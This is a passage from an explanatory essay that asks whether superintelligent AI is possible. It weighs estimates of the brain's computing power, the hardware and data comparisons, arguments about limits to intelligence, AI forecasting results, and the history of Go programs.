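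Someone might try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. For example, people can work through a cipher with pencil and paper, and nobody could predict the output without the key. Guerzhoy replies that this would be true but uninteresting, since no one needs a machine to guess the results of a secret cipher. A successful repair would need a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which does not exist. It would also have to deal with inductive bias, the built-in tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. Children, for instance, learn human behaviour from a modest number of examples because evolution has given them brains suited to the job. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is feasible.

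In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy also argues from evolution. If physical processes cannot feasibly produce creatures with human-level language, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This argument is suggestive but less rigorous than the rest of his case. Evolution did not learn from examples of human behaviour, so it solved a different problem from Dr Ingenia's. Complexity theory also describes how the computation needed grows as problems get larger, but evolution produced human language only once.

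Even a repaired proof would not settle step one, because van Rooij and colleagues require Dr Ingenia's program to behave like a human being, which a superintelligence does not have to do. A superintelligent chemist, for example, would only have to get the chemistry right. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, without examples of human play. The wider purpose of the 2024 paper is to stop cognitive scientists from treating AI systems as models of the human mind, and van Rooij and Guest repeat that warning to psychologists in a later paper, according to Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*. They may be right about that, since a machine can solve a problem without showing how people solve it.

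### What experts think, and about what

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including AI researchers, philosophers, forecasters and specialists in digital minds. The median respondent put the probability that digital minds are possible in principle at 90 per cent. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, so respondents were judging whether machines could be conscious. Their estimate is therefore not expert support for step one, which is about intelligence.

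The figure bears on step one indirectly. Most arguments that only living tissue can support a mind are about consciousness, and this group mostly rejected them even for consciousness. Someone who thinks silicon can support experience has little reason to think it cannot support reasoning. But Caviola and Saad recruited partly through research groups that study digital minds, and they warn that people who find such minds plausible or important were probably overrepresented.

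Confusing the two questions leads to errors in both directions. Fisher and Severini, for instance, discuss whether machines could be intelligent by citing Searle and the philosopher Colin McGinn, whose best-known arguments are about understanding and consciousness. They add that the question is not open to scientific proof. That may be true of consciousness, which has no agreed test, but it is much less true of intelligence as the ability to solve problems, because examiners can set the problems and mark the answers. The reverse error is to conclude that a machine has feelings because it gives brilliant answers. Either inference would need a theory that connects performance with experience.

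### From "possible" to "soon"

Van Rooij and colleagues object that people within AI often mistake possibility for likelihood, and the field's history supports their objection. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, announced that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle every kind of problem to which people had applied their minds. The theoretical grounds for his optimism were much the same as today's, but the future he predicted was not close.

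Every bacterium is a living cell made of ordinary chemicals, but Klainerman points out that biologists have tried for seventy years to make life from such chemicals without success. He uses the comparison to cast doubt on self-improving AI, but it applies equally to anyone who uses the existence of brains to predict when artificial ones will be built.

Caviola and Saad's respondents gave a median probability of 90 per cent that digital minds are possible at all, but 73 per cent that anyone will ever create one. Their median probability of creation was 65 per cent by 2100, 50 per cent by 2050 and 20 per cent by 2030.

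## Comparing the brain's computing power with that of machines

A machine can be possible in principle but need hardware that nobody could build. For example, it is easy to write a program that plays perfect chess by examining every possible game, but there are far more possible games than atoms in the observable universe, so no computer could finish running it. If matching a human mind took computing power on that scale, step one would be true, but nobody could build a superintelligent machine. To find out whether it does, researchers have tried to estimate the brain's computing power in FLOP per second and compare it with that of computers.

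### Estimating the brain's compute

Neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic, so the brain has no processing speed that anyone could simply look up. A better question is how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer, given the right software, to do the brain's cognitive tasks. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts about this for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, describes several methods, which give very different ranges:

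| Method | FLOP per second for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Counting synapses and spikes | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Scaling up from the retina (edge and motion detection) | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Scaling up from the retina (neural-network models of its cells) | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Scaling up from the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Energy limit | at most about 7 × 10²¹ |

Carlsmith relies most on the count of synapses and spikes. A spike is the electrical pulse a neuron sends when it fires, and a synapse is a junction where the pulse affects another neuron. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith thinks a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses each second. A simple model of one spike's effect on the receiving neuron takes about one FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the process is more complicated, which gives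 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Learning probably fits within the same range, because many of the changes it involves are slow. Carlsmith also expects neuropeptides and other chemical signals to add little, because they are slower and less precise than spikes.

Another way to estimate the brain's computing power is to scale up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists know roughly what it does. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer needs about 10⁹ calculations per second to detect edges and motion as the retina does. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. But the retina also anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light, so Moravec's figure may be too low. Neural networks that predict the firing of real retinal cells need at least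 10,000 times as much computation, but they may use more than necessary, and Carlsmith treats them as weak evidence. The estimate from the visual cortex involves even more guesswork, because nobody knows how much of the cortex does the same job as an image-sorting program, and Carlsmith calls some of the inputs "very made-up".

The energy limit comes from Landauer's principle in physics, according to which erasing a bit of information always takes a minimum amount of energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and even an ideal computer with that much power could do only about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP per second. Matching the brain could take more than that, because the brain might work in a way that erases fewer bits than ordinary arithmetic does. Several of the experts were nevertheless confident that it would take far less.

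Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that the task requires more than 10²¹. All these figures estimate what would suffice, and the minimum could be lower, since evolution had to build the brain out of cells and could never redesign it from scratch.

Some researchers give much higher numbers. The full report, Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), cites the neuroscientist Henry Markram's estimate that simulating every molecule in real time would take about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP per second. Participants at a workshop on brain emulation leaned towards a level of detail that would take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵. Most of these figures are for simulating brain tissue rather than matching its performance. Work on single neurons poses a more serious challenge to the lower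 estimates. One group needed a deep neural network to reproduce how a single neuron responds to its inputs, and applying that model to every neuron would take about 10²¹ FLOP per second.

Carlsmith also admits that the experts who agreed to talk to him probably leaned towards low estimates, and that neuroscientists understand very little about how the brain processes information. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a simple microprocessor. They could observe and manipulate every part of it, but the methods still failed to reveal how the chip organises its work. The range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ is therefore an informed guess that could be wrong by several powers of ten.

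### A human upbringing in FLOP

A newborn brain can't prove theorems or run a company, so a fair comparison has to include learning. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain does the equivalent of

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

between birth and the age of 30. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ gives 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP for the same upbringing.

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision commonly used for training, which matches Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain. By that estimate, a thousand H100s at full speed would do as much computation in 12 days as a brain does in a 30-year upbringing. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to *Trends in AI*, a set of figures from the nonprofit institute Epoch AI. That comes to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP per second,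 and Carlsmith thinks matching a brain is unlikely to take more than 10²¹.

Training runs have passed the human figure too. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate of any model, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is more than 900 upbringings' worth of compute at the central human estimate and about nine at the top of the human range. Developers often keep such figures secret, and about half of the notable models in the database have no compute estimate. Epoch AI's most speculative estimates could be wrong by a factor of 31 in either direction, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. If the figure for GPT-6 Astra were 31 times too high, the model would still have had about 30 upbringings' worth of compute at the central human estimate. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold each year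 since 2020.

Matching the brain takes memory as well as arithmetic. At one byte per synapse, which Bostrom considered reasonable, the brain's synapses would fill 100 to 1,000 terabytes. A leading AI chip has about 0.3 terabytes of fast memory, so storing them would take hundreds or thousands of chips. A large data centre has that many, but the popular claim that one chip equals one brain is true only of arithmetic.

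The brain also uses far less energy than machines do. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, a single AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, or 50 times as much as a brain. In 30 years a brain uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours, roughly half of what an average American home uses in one year, whereas a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's uses something like 100 million kilowatt-hours or more. This is a disadvantage for machines, but it does not rule out human-level AI. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one chip costs 10 cents an hour. If matching a brain took 100 chips, the electricity would cost $10 an hour, less than most skilled workers earn.

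### Rerunning evolution

The calculation based on a human upbringing may underestimate the computing power a machine would need, because a baby is born with a brain and ways of learning that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. In the worst case, developers would have to repeat that evolutionary process.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate of the computation required. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals with nervous systems were alive at any one time, most of them as simple as tiny worms, and that each did the equivalent of about 10⁴ FLOP per second. Nervous systems have existed for somewhat more than 10¹⁶ seconds. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 10⁴¹ FLOP, or a hundred trillion times the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra.

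No one is likely ever to do this by brute force. Even a computer working at Landauer's limit would need about half the energy humanity now uses in a year, and real chips are far less efficient. The estimate is useful as an upper bound because, as in Chalmers's argument from evolution, engineers have the foresight that evolution lacked. But the bound could be too low, because it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world in which the animals lived, and because evolution on Earth may have been lucky.

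Training a human-level machine probably requires somewhere between 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, but correcting most plausible errors in the lower figure would not raise it very far towards the upper one. If a brain needs 10²¹ FLOP per second, an upbringing takes 10³⁰ FLOP. The total would be the same if a brain needs only 10¹⁵ FLOP per second but machines learn a million times less efficiently than people. Either way, developers would need about 1,000 times as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI finds that computing performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. At that rate, a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost as much in 17 years as GPT-6 Astra's did in 2026. Progress in chips will probably slow down, but a thousandfold gain takes only ten doublings, and one every eight years would achieve it by 2110.

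A war over Taiwan, where a single company makes nearly all the leading AI chips, could set the industry back by years. But 84 years is long enough to build factories elsewhere. Hardware limits are therefore unlikely to rule out superintelligence in that time. They would do so only if the brain and learning both required far more computing power than most of the evidence suggests, or if progress in chips almost stopped.

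### The hardware arrived before the intelligence

Bostrom's 1998 article put the brain's computing power between 10¹⁴ operations per second, which was Moravec's estimate, and 10¹⁷, an estimate based on the number of synapses. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Bostrom calculated that if computers kept improving as they had been, they would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

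Both predictions came true. IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2005, and by 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku reached about 4 × 10¹⁷. Neither machine was intelligent. Bostrom had said that software was necessary too, and guessed that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's learning methods well enough for programmers to copy them, but neuroscientists still don't understand them that well.

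Bostrom also thought that backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust each number in a neural network, did not scale well beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers have since used it to train networks with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers. So the forecast was right about hardware, which followed a steady trend, but wrong about software, which had no such trend. Even if computers have matched the brain's computing power, it doesn't follow that human-level AI must be close, because the same inference would already have failed in 2005.

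### Missing algorithms and scarce data

The main objection to this comparison is that computing power is useless without the right algorithm. A warehouse of the fastest chips does nothing without a program, and nobody knows the brain's program. GPT-6 Astra is evidence for this objection, because it was trained with 900 upbringings' worth of computation and still doesn't do everything a 30-year-old can.

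Recent models show how much the method matters. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, in what was then the largest known training run. Yet *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Anthropic's frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often considerably less, according to a company statement relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a note on LessWrong.

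The best reply is that machine learning uses compute to produce part of the algorithm. As Carlsmith puts it, training turns computation and data into software that people would not know how to code directly. More compute also lets a company test more training methods before it commits to one. (Step four covers whether a shortage of compute would hold back AI researchers that are themselves machines.) This reply weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to choose the network's design and the task on which it trains, and some abilities may need a design that nobody has tried.

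People also learn from far less data. By age 13, a child has heard or read about 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on about 15 trillion word fragments, roughly 100,000 times as much text. The difference is smaller in games but still large. AlphaGo Zero, the forerunner of AlphaZero, played about five million games of Go during training, whereas a professional who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000.

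Children also take in a huge amount of information through their eyes, but this can't be the main explanation, because children who are born blind learn to speak and reason perfectly well. A better explanation is that evolution gave the brain a good way of learning. Evolution can't have supplied much ready-made knowledge, since the human genome holds less than a gigabyte. Bostrom cites experiments suggesting that much of this learning ability is general. When researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, that region learned to respond to visual features. People who lost their sight early in life use their visual cortex to read Braille.

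If so, a more efficient learning method exists and is compact enough to fit in a genome. That is encouraging for anyone hoping to find it, but we can't tell from this how long the search will take.

Machines can often do without such a method. AlphaGo Zero needed about 45 times as many games as the professional and still became superhuman, because it could play the extra games quickly. Training on so many examples also works wherever a computer can generate problems and check the answers, as it can in much of mathematics and programming. It works badly where each example is slow or expensive to obtain. Nobody can run five million clinical trials or negotiate five million peace treaties to train a network, so in those fields a machine would have to apply what it had learned elsewhere or learn from a few cases, as people do.

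## Step two: is human level an upper limit?

Step two is true if nothing in physics, the theory of computation or the problems themselves stops machines at or near the level of the best people. Chalmers lists three ways it could fail. People might already be about as intelligent as anything can be. Higher levels might exist, but people might be unable to build a machine that reaches them. Or each improvement might be smaller than the last, so progress levels off a little above human level.

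### What hardware and copying add

A neuron fires up to about 200 times a second, while the clock in an ordinary processor ticks about three billion times a second, 15 million times as often. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second. Light in a glass fibre travels at about 200 million metres per second, more than a million times faster. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book about the intelligence explosion, gives a ratio of about four million because it uses a nerve speed of 75 metres per second and the speed of light in a vacuum.

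Today's AI systems think much more slowly than these ratios might suggest, because a large language model has to do billions of calculations for each fragment of a word. It typically writes tens or hundreds of fragments a second, which is much faster than anyone talks but nowhere near a million times faster. Harris's figure of 20,000 years of research in a week assumes that thinking speeds up as much as the circuits do, which isn't true of today's systems.

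Faster signals also allow longer chains of reasoning and larger machines. In half a second, a neuron that fires 200 times a second has time for only about 100 steps in a row, so the brain relies on doing a huge number of things in parallel. A computer can do that too, but it can also run millions of steps in sequence. A nerve signal takes about a thousandth of a second to cross the brain, and in that time light in a glass fibre travels about 200 kilometres. Signals could therefore cross a machine the size of a large building faster than they cross a brain.

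Human brains can't expand as easily as machines can. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and an adult's brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, which our ancestors had to get from the food they found. An engineer who needs a bigger machine can add chips and a larger power supply. Bostrom wrote in The Conversation that the ultimate limits of information processing in machines far exceed those of a biological brain, even an enhanced one. Size alone is not enough to surpass human intelligence, though, since elephants haven't done so with brains about three times as heavy as ours.

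Copying may matter more than speed. Training a surgeon takes about 30 years from birth, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning. A trained network is a file, and a copy has all the skills of the original. One server can also use a single copy for many tasks at the same time.

Copies can pool what they learn, too. During training, thousands of chips each process different text and calculate how to adjust the network. The system averages these adjustments and applies the result to every copy, so each copy benefits from text it never processed. People have to pass on what they know by talking, writing and demonstrating, and much gets lost. Most AI systems don't yet pool what they learn from daily work this way, so developers have to train them again.

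### Ten times the speed and a thousand copies

Suppose a company has an AI exactly as good as a very good medical researcher. It runs ten times as fast as a person, and the company can afford 1,000 copies. In one year the copies do 10,000 researcher-years of work, though they don't necessarily make 10,000 years of progress.

Imagine a drug that would take one researcher ten years to develop. Five of those years go on work that many people could share, such as reading papers and comparing molecules. Two years go on reasoning in which each step depends on the one before, and three on waiting for the results of trials in patients. If *P* is the work that can be shared, *S* the reasoning that has to happen in sequence and *W* the waiting, a team of *n* copies running at *s* times human speed needs

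*T* = *P*/(*sn*) + *S*/*s* + *W*.

| Part of the project | One researcher | 1,000 copies at ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Work that can be shared (*P*) | 5 years | about 4 hours |
| Reasoning in sequence (*S*) | 2 years | about 2.4 months |
| Waiting for trials (*W*) | 3 years | 3 years |
| Total | 10 years | about 3 years and 2 months |

The project goes only about three times as fast, and running a million times faster would save just two more months. A mathematician with the same seven years of thinking to do but no trials to run would finish in about ten weeks, 35 times as fast. So the same machine can transform one field and make much less difference to another.

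Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that delays like the one in the drug trial will keep AI's progress slow. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they contrast AlphaZero, which mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, with driverless cars, which took more than two decades because mistakes on a real road are dangerous. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. On this view, driverless cars took decades because existing systems need too many examples, and there is no reason to think that humans need the fewest examples possible. This is a good answer about driving but a weaker one about medicine, because even the cleverest observer must wait three years to see a side effect that takes that long to appear. A better researcher could still save time by choosing more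 promising drugs to test.

Copies of one system also tend to share its blind spots. If the AI can't find the idea that would solve a problem, a thousand copies probably won't find it either. Adding more minds can even make a team worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a forecasting tournament on the website Metaculus in which a team of the ten best AI forecasters almost matched a team of professionals, but a team of all 274 did far worse. Those were different programs, not copies, but the result shows that adding more forecasters doesn't make up for lower quality. Speed and copying would make a human-level AI far more productive than any person, but it would also have to think better to have better ideas than the best people could reach even with plenty of time.

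### Why evolution stopped where it did

It would be strange if human intelligence were a universal upper limit. Natural selection enlarged our ancestors' brains until the need for more food, dangerous births and long childhoods outweighed the benefits to survival and reproduction. The brain size at which this happened depended on the anatomy and diet of one kind of primate. A similar trade-off limits cheetahs to about 100 kilometres per hour, which is not the maximum possible speed on land. Chalmers adds that brains reached their present level only recently in evolutionary terms, so it would be surprising if they were already at the highest level possible.

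The differences between people are also evidence against an upper limit close to human level. When people reach the limit of a task, the best of them perform about equally well. Any two careful players of noughts and crosses, for instance, will draw every game. In mathematics, though, a few people solve problems that defeat equally well-trained colleagues, and it would be odd if the best of them had reached the limit of what is possible.

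Human intelligence might also be a local maximum, meaning that any small change to a mind like ours would make it worse, even though much better minds are possible. Evolution does get stuck in this way. In the human eye, for example, the nerve fibres run in front of the cells that detect light, leaving a blind spot where they exit, and no series of small improvements has moved them behind. Chalmers gives two reasons to think engineers could avoid this problem. Minds can vary in so many ways that some small change would probably still improve them, and a designer can go straight to a different design without building the worse ones in between.

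Engineers also don't have to be as clever as what they build. The programmers of AlphaZero could not have beaten it at chess. They wrote the learning procedure, and the skill came from training. Anyone who thinks people can't build something better than themselves has to explain why this works for chess but not for other tasks.

These arguments make an upper limit at exactly human level unlikely. They are much weaker evidence about how far above us the limit is, or how much work it would take to get there.

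### How far away are the limits?

Michael Winikoff, an information scientist at the University of Otago, argued in 2017 that nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible. He points out that nothing travels faster than light, that no program can solve certain problems, and that other problems have no efficient solution, so intelligence may have limits too. He compares intelligence to a skydiver, who stops accelerating at terminal velocity, when air resistance balances gravity.

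Winikoff is right that there must be limits to intelligence, but step two fails only if they lie near human level. His own analogy is terminal velocity, which depends on the falling body and the air around it. A skydiver falling face down reaches about 200 kilometres per hour. In 2012 Felix Baumgartner jumped from a balloon 39 kilometres up, where the air is very thin, and reached more than 1,300. Similarly, the limit for brains made of slow cells inside a skull need not be the limit for a data centre.

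The most common mistake in step two is to assume that because intelligence has limits, those limits must be close to human level. People also make the opposite mistake of assuming that machines will get close to whatever physics allows. Bostrom mentions AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that would be superintelligent if it had enough computing power, but the amount it needs is physically impossible. AIXI shows that the idea of superintelligence isn't contradictory, but it doesn't show that anyone can build a superintelligent machine.

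Winikoff also cites a survey in which AI researchers thought explosive progress after human-level AI was possible but improbable. He takes this as a sign that experts doubt superintelligence itself. But the survey question was about speed, and a researcher who doubts that progress will be explosive may still expect machines to overtake people gradually.

Computational limits apply to people as well as machines, and they often leave plenty of room for machines to do better. To be superhuman, a machine only has to get closer to the best answer than people do. Nobody can calculate perfect play in chess, yet computers play far better than any grandmaster. A delivery company with 100 stops can't check every possible route, but software finds shorter routes than a human dispatcher does.

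Chaotic systems are harder to predict because small measurement errors grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, measuring the starting conditions twice as accurately extends the forecast by only two days, and measuring them a thousand times as accurately extends it by about 20. A superintelligence would beat human forecasters, but it couldn't predict next year's weather day by day.

Diminishing returns need similar care. *Summary*, an online digest of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", reports his view that 50 years of growth in computer hardware have brought less than proportional gains in machine intelligence. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a machine's score on some open-ended scale. Going from 50 points to 60 then costs ten times as much compute, and going from 60 to 70 costs ten times as much again. The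 returns diminish steeply, but there is no ceiling. A ceiling appears only if the gains themselves shrink fast enough, as they do when each is half the one before. Thorstad's evidence fits the first pattern as well as the second, so it suggests that superhuman machines could be expensive, not that they are impossible. (Whether AI research also gets harder as it advances is a question for step four.)

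Extra ability may also stop bringing gains for reasons that have nothing to do with minds. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten) describes an entrepreneur who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Asked whether it could do the same again, he said no, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money.

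### Are people near the limit in forecasting and persuasion?

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more specific claim than Winikoff. They accept that AI can far surpass people at games such as chess, but think few real-world tasks are like this. In many others, they say, chance limits how far error can be reduced, and "human performance is essentially near that limit". They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

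Forecasting is a good test because it is easy to score. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If an event has a true probability *p* and someone forecasts *f*, the expected score is

(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the forecaster's own error, which a better forecaster can reduce to zero. The second is chance, so even a perfect forecaster can expect a score of 0.21 on an event that really has a 70 per cent probability. Narayanan and Kapoor are in effect saying that the first term is already small for the best people.

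But nobody can observe *p*, and its value depends on what a forecaster could know. An election that looks like a coin toss to someone with three polls may look nearly certain to someone with 300. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) therefore argues that better measurements and models would reduce some of the error that researchers call irreducible, though some randomness may always remain.

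A 2010 study supports Narayanan and Kapoor. It found that prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, were only 3 to 6 per cent more accurate than simple statistical models at forecasting sports results and film revenues. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues try to keep games unpredictable by using salary caps and player drafts to even out the teams. The markets' Brier score, a measure of forecast accuracy, was only 0.04 better for sports than answering 50 per cent every time. On Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, professional forecasters beat that baseline by 0.13. World events are evidently more predictable than sports, but this doesn't show how much more a machine could predict.

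AI systems have recently caught up with the best human forecasters or come very close. Wilson compares a team of top AI forecasters with Metaculus's professionals in six tournaments. The AI team trailed by 11 points per question in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. The last gap is far too small to be statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute finds in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

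That comparison has weaknesses. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to adjust for the difficulty of newer questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions concern weather, sports and finance, where access to data helps machines. It also says that with so many systems entering, one will eventually do well by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the criticisms are reasonable.

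Reaching human level doesn't settle the argument, because both sides expected machines to get at least close. Alexander points out that the test is whether they now level off or keep improving. In July 2026 he thought we would have a good idea within a year and a decisive answer within two. One result from August favours a nearby limit. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, where some questions come with the current price from a prediction market. After allowing for the number of tests, no forecaster, human or machine, reliably beat that price. But a market price combines the judgement of many informed people, and a small improvement on it would be hard to detect in so many tests.

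Alexander has tried to estimate how much better than humans AI could become at forecasting. He uses a scale on which an average person scores 0, professional forecasters about 35, the best human team 40 to 50 and a perfect forecaster 100. By analogy with earlier advances in forecasting and with the history of computer chess, he gets possible maximum scores for AI of 56, 65 and 85. If a prediction market gave a 50 per cent chance to an event that was going to happen, AIs with those scores would on average give it 54, 56 or 62 per cent. He admits that these are guesses, but they show that a machine could beat everyone at forecasting and still be wrong about a great deal.

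If so, a superintelligence might never be *far* better than people at predicting elections. The definition allows for this, since it requires machines to excel at practically every task, not all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would defeat step two only if people were close to the limit across a large share of important work. Political forecasting is a poor guide to other work, because chance plays an unusually large part in it. When a chemist looks for a better catalyst or an engineer looks for a bug, there is an answer to find. People can also often control things they can't predict. A pilot can't predict where the next gust will push the plane, but an autopilot corrects for each gust as it comes.

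Persuasion probably isn't limited by chance in the same way. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, analyses it as a computational problem that people and machines both face. More computing power should help if persuasion is hard because finding the right argument takes a long search, but not if it is hard because people refuse to act against their interests whatever anyone says. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, lists Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that events have refuted or soon will. That is premature for forecasting, at least, because matching the best people is not the same as outperforming them.

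When Narayanan and Kapoor refer to people with tools, it also matters how much of the thinking the tool does. Someone using a spreadsheet still does the thinking. But a person who matches the best chess program by copying its moves shows only how well the program plays. Likewise, if an AI produces the forecast and the person only approves it, the team's success shows what the AI can do.

### Can a machine learn from people and surpass them?

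Language models begin by learning to predict human writing, so it seems they can't become better than the people who wrote it, just as a perfect mimic of mediocre pianists would play like a mediocre pianist.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small language models on games from the website Lichess, using only players rated below a certain level. The training data consisted of written lists of moves and the results, without the rules or a picture of the board. A model trained only on players rated up to 1000 played at about 1450 to 1500. By the standard rating formula, a player at that level wins more than 90 per cent of the points against someone rated 1000.

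The improvement came from averaging out mistakes. Suppose 40 per cent of players find the best move in some position, while the other 60 per cent divide equally among six different blunders. A model that copies the players' choices in proportion plays the best move 40 per cent of the time, but one that always picks the most common move plays it every time, because only 10 per cent of players choose each blunder. Developers control this with a setting called temperature. The lower it is, the more strongly the model favours its most likely move. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a model that reproduces the players' choices in the same proportions can't beat the best of them. In the experiment, the model outperformed the players it learned from only at low temperatures, and most of the gain came from a small number of positions where it avoided a serious mistake.

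Averaging works only if people make different mistakes. When most players fall for the same trap, the most common move is the wrong one. The researchers found less variety in the moves of players rated up to 1500, which may be why a third model, trained on those players, did not surpass them. They also warn that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert. The experiment shows that an imitator can beat the people it imitates, but it doesn't show how to reach superintelligence.

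Combining specialists has a related effect. Zhang and colleagues proved that if each expert is good at a different part of a task and guesses randomly at the rest, a model can learn what each does well and outperform them all. A model trained on the writings of cardiologists, tax lawyers and engineers has broader knowledge than any of them, although this alone doesn't make it better at cardiology than the best cardiologist.

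To get further, developers use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. A proof-checking program accepts any valid proof, even one that no person could have found, so the procedure has no built-in limit at human level. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, used to doubt that language models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge. He writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that the models' solutions to important open problems in mathematics changed his mind.

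This method has its own limits. Training can only strengthen successes if the model sometimes succeeds, so developers need problems that are neither too easy nor hopeless. They also need a reliable way to check the answers. Where people supply the reward, a model can still surpass them to some extent, because recognising a good answer is often easier than thinking of one. But if the raters can't tell a brilliant legal strategy from one that merely sounds brilliant, training will reward both. And some answers, such as a plan for a country's pension system, may take decades to check.

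## The record: where machines have passed the best people and where they have not

If human level is not an upper limit, machines should be able to pass the best people at a task and then keep improving. They did so in board games years ago. They began to do so in research mathematics in 2026, and that is much closer to the work a superintelligence would have to do. Even the strongest models still do worse than an ordinary professional at some other kinds of work.

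### Go, from novice to champion

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board and try to surround territory. Programs played the game badly for decades, partly because it has far more possible positions than chess. A stronger player can give a weaker one a handicap of extra stones at the start, so the handicaps in matches between people and programs show how the gap closed.

| Date | Program | Opponent | Program's extra stones | Result for the program |
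|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Many Faces of Go | A strong amateur | 29 | Lost |
| 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan, a professional | 9 | Won |
| 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki, a professional | 4 | Won |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, the European champion | None | Won 5–0 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles | None | Won 4–1 |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo | Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world | None | Won 3–0 |

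The first Go programs date from the late 1960s. Go programs took nearly half a century to reach the level of Fan Hui, a professional well below the world's best, but only five more months to beat Lee Sedol. Chess programs took 30 years to cover a similar range. Mac Hack played in tournaments as a weak amateur in 1967, and Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

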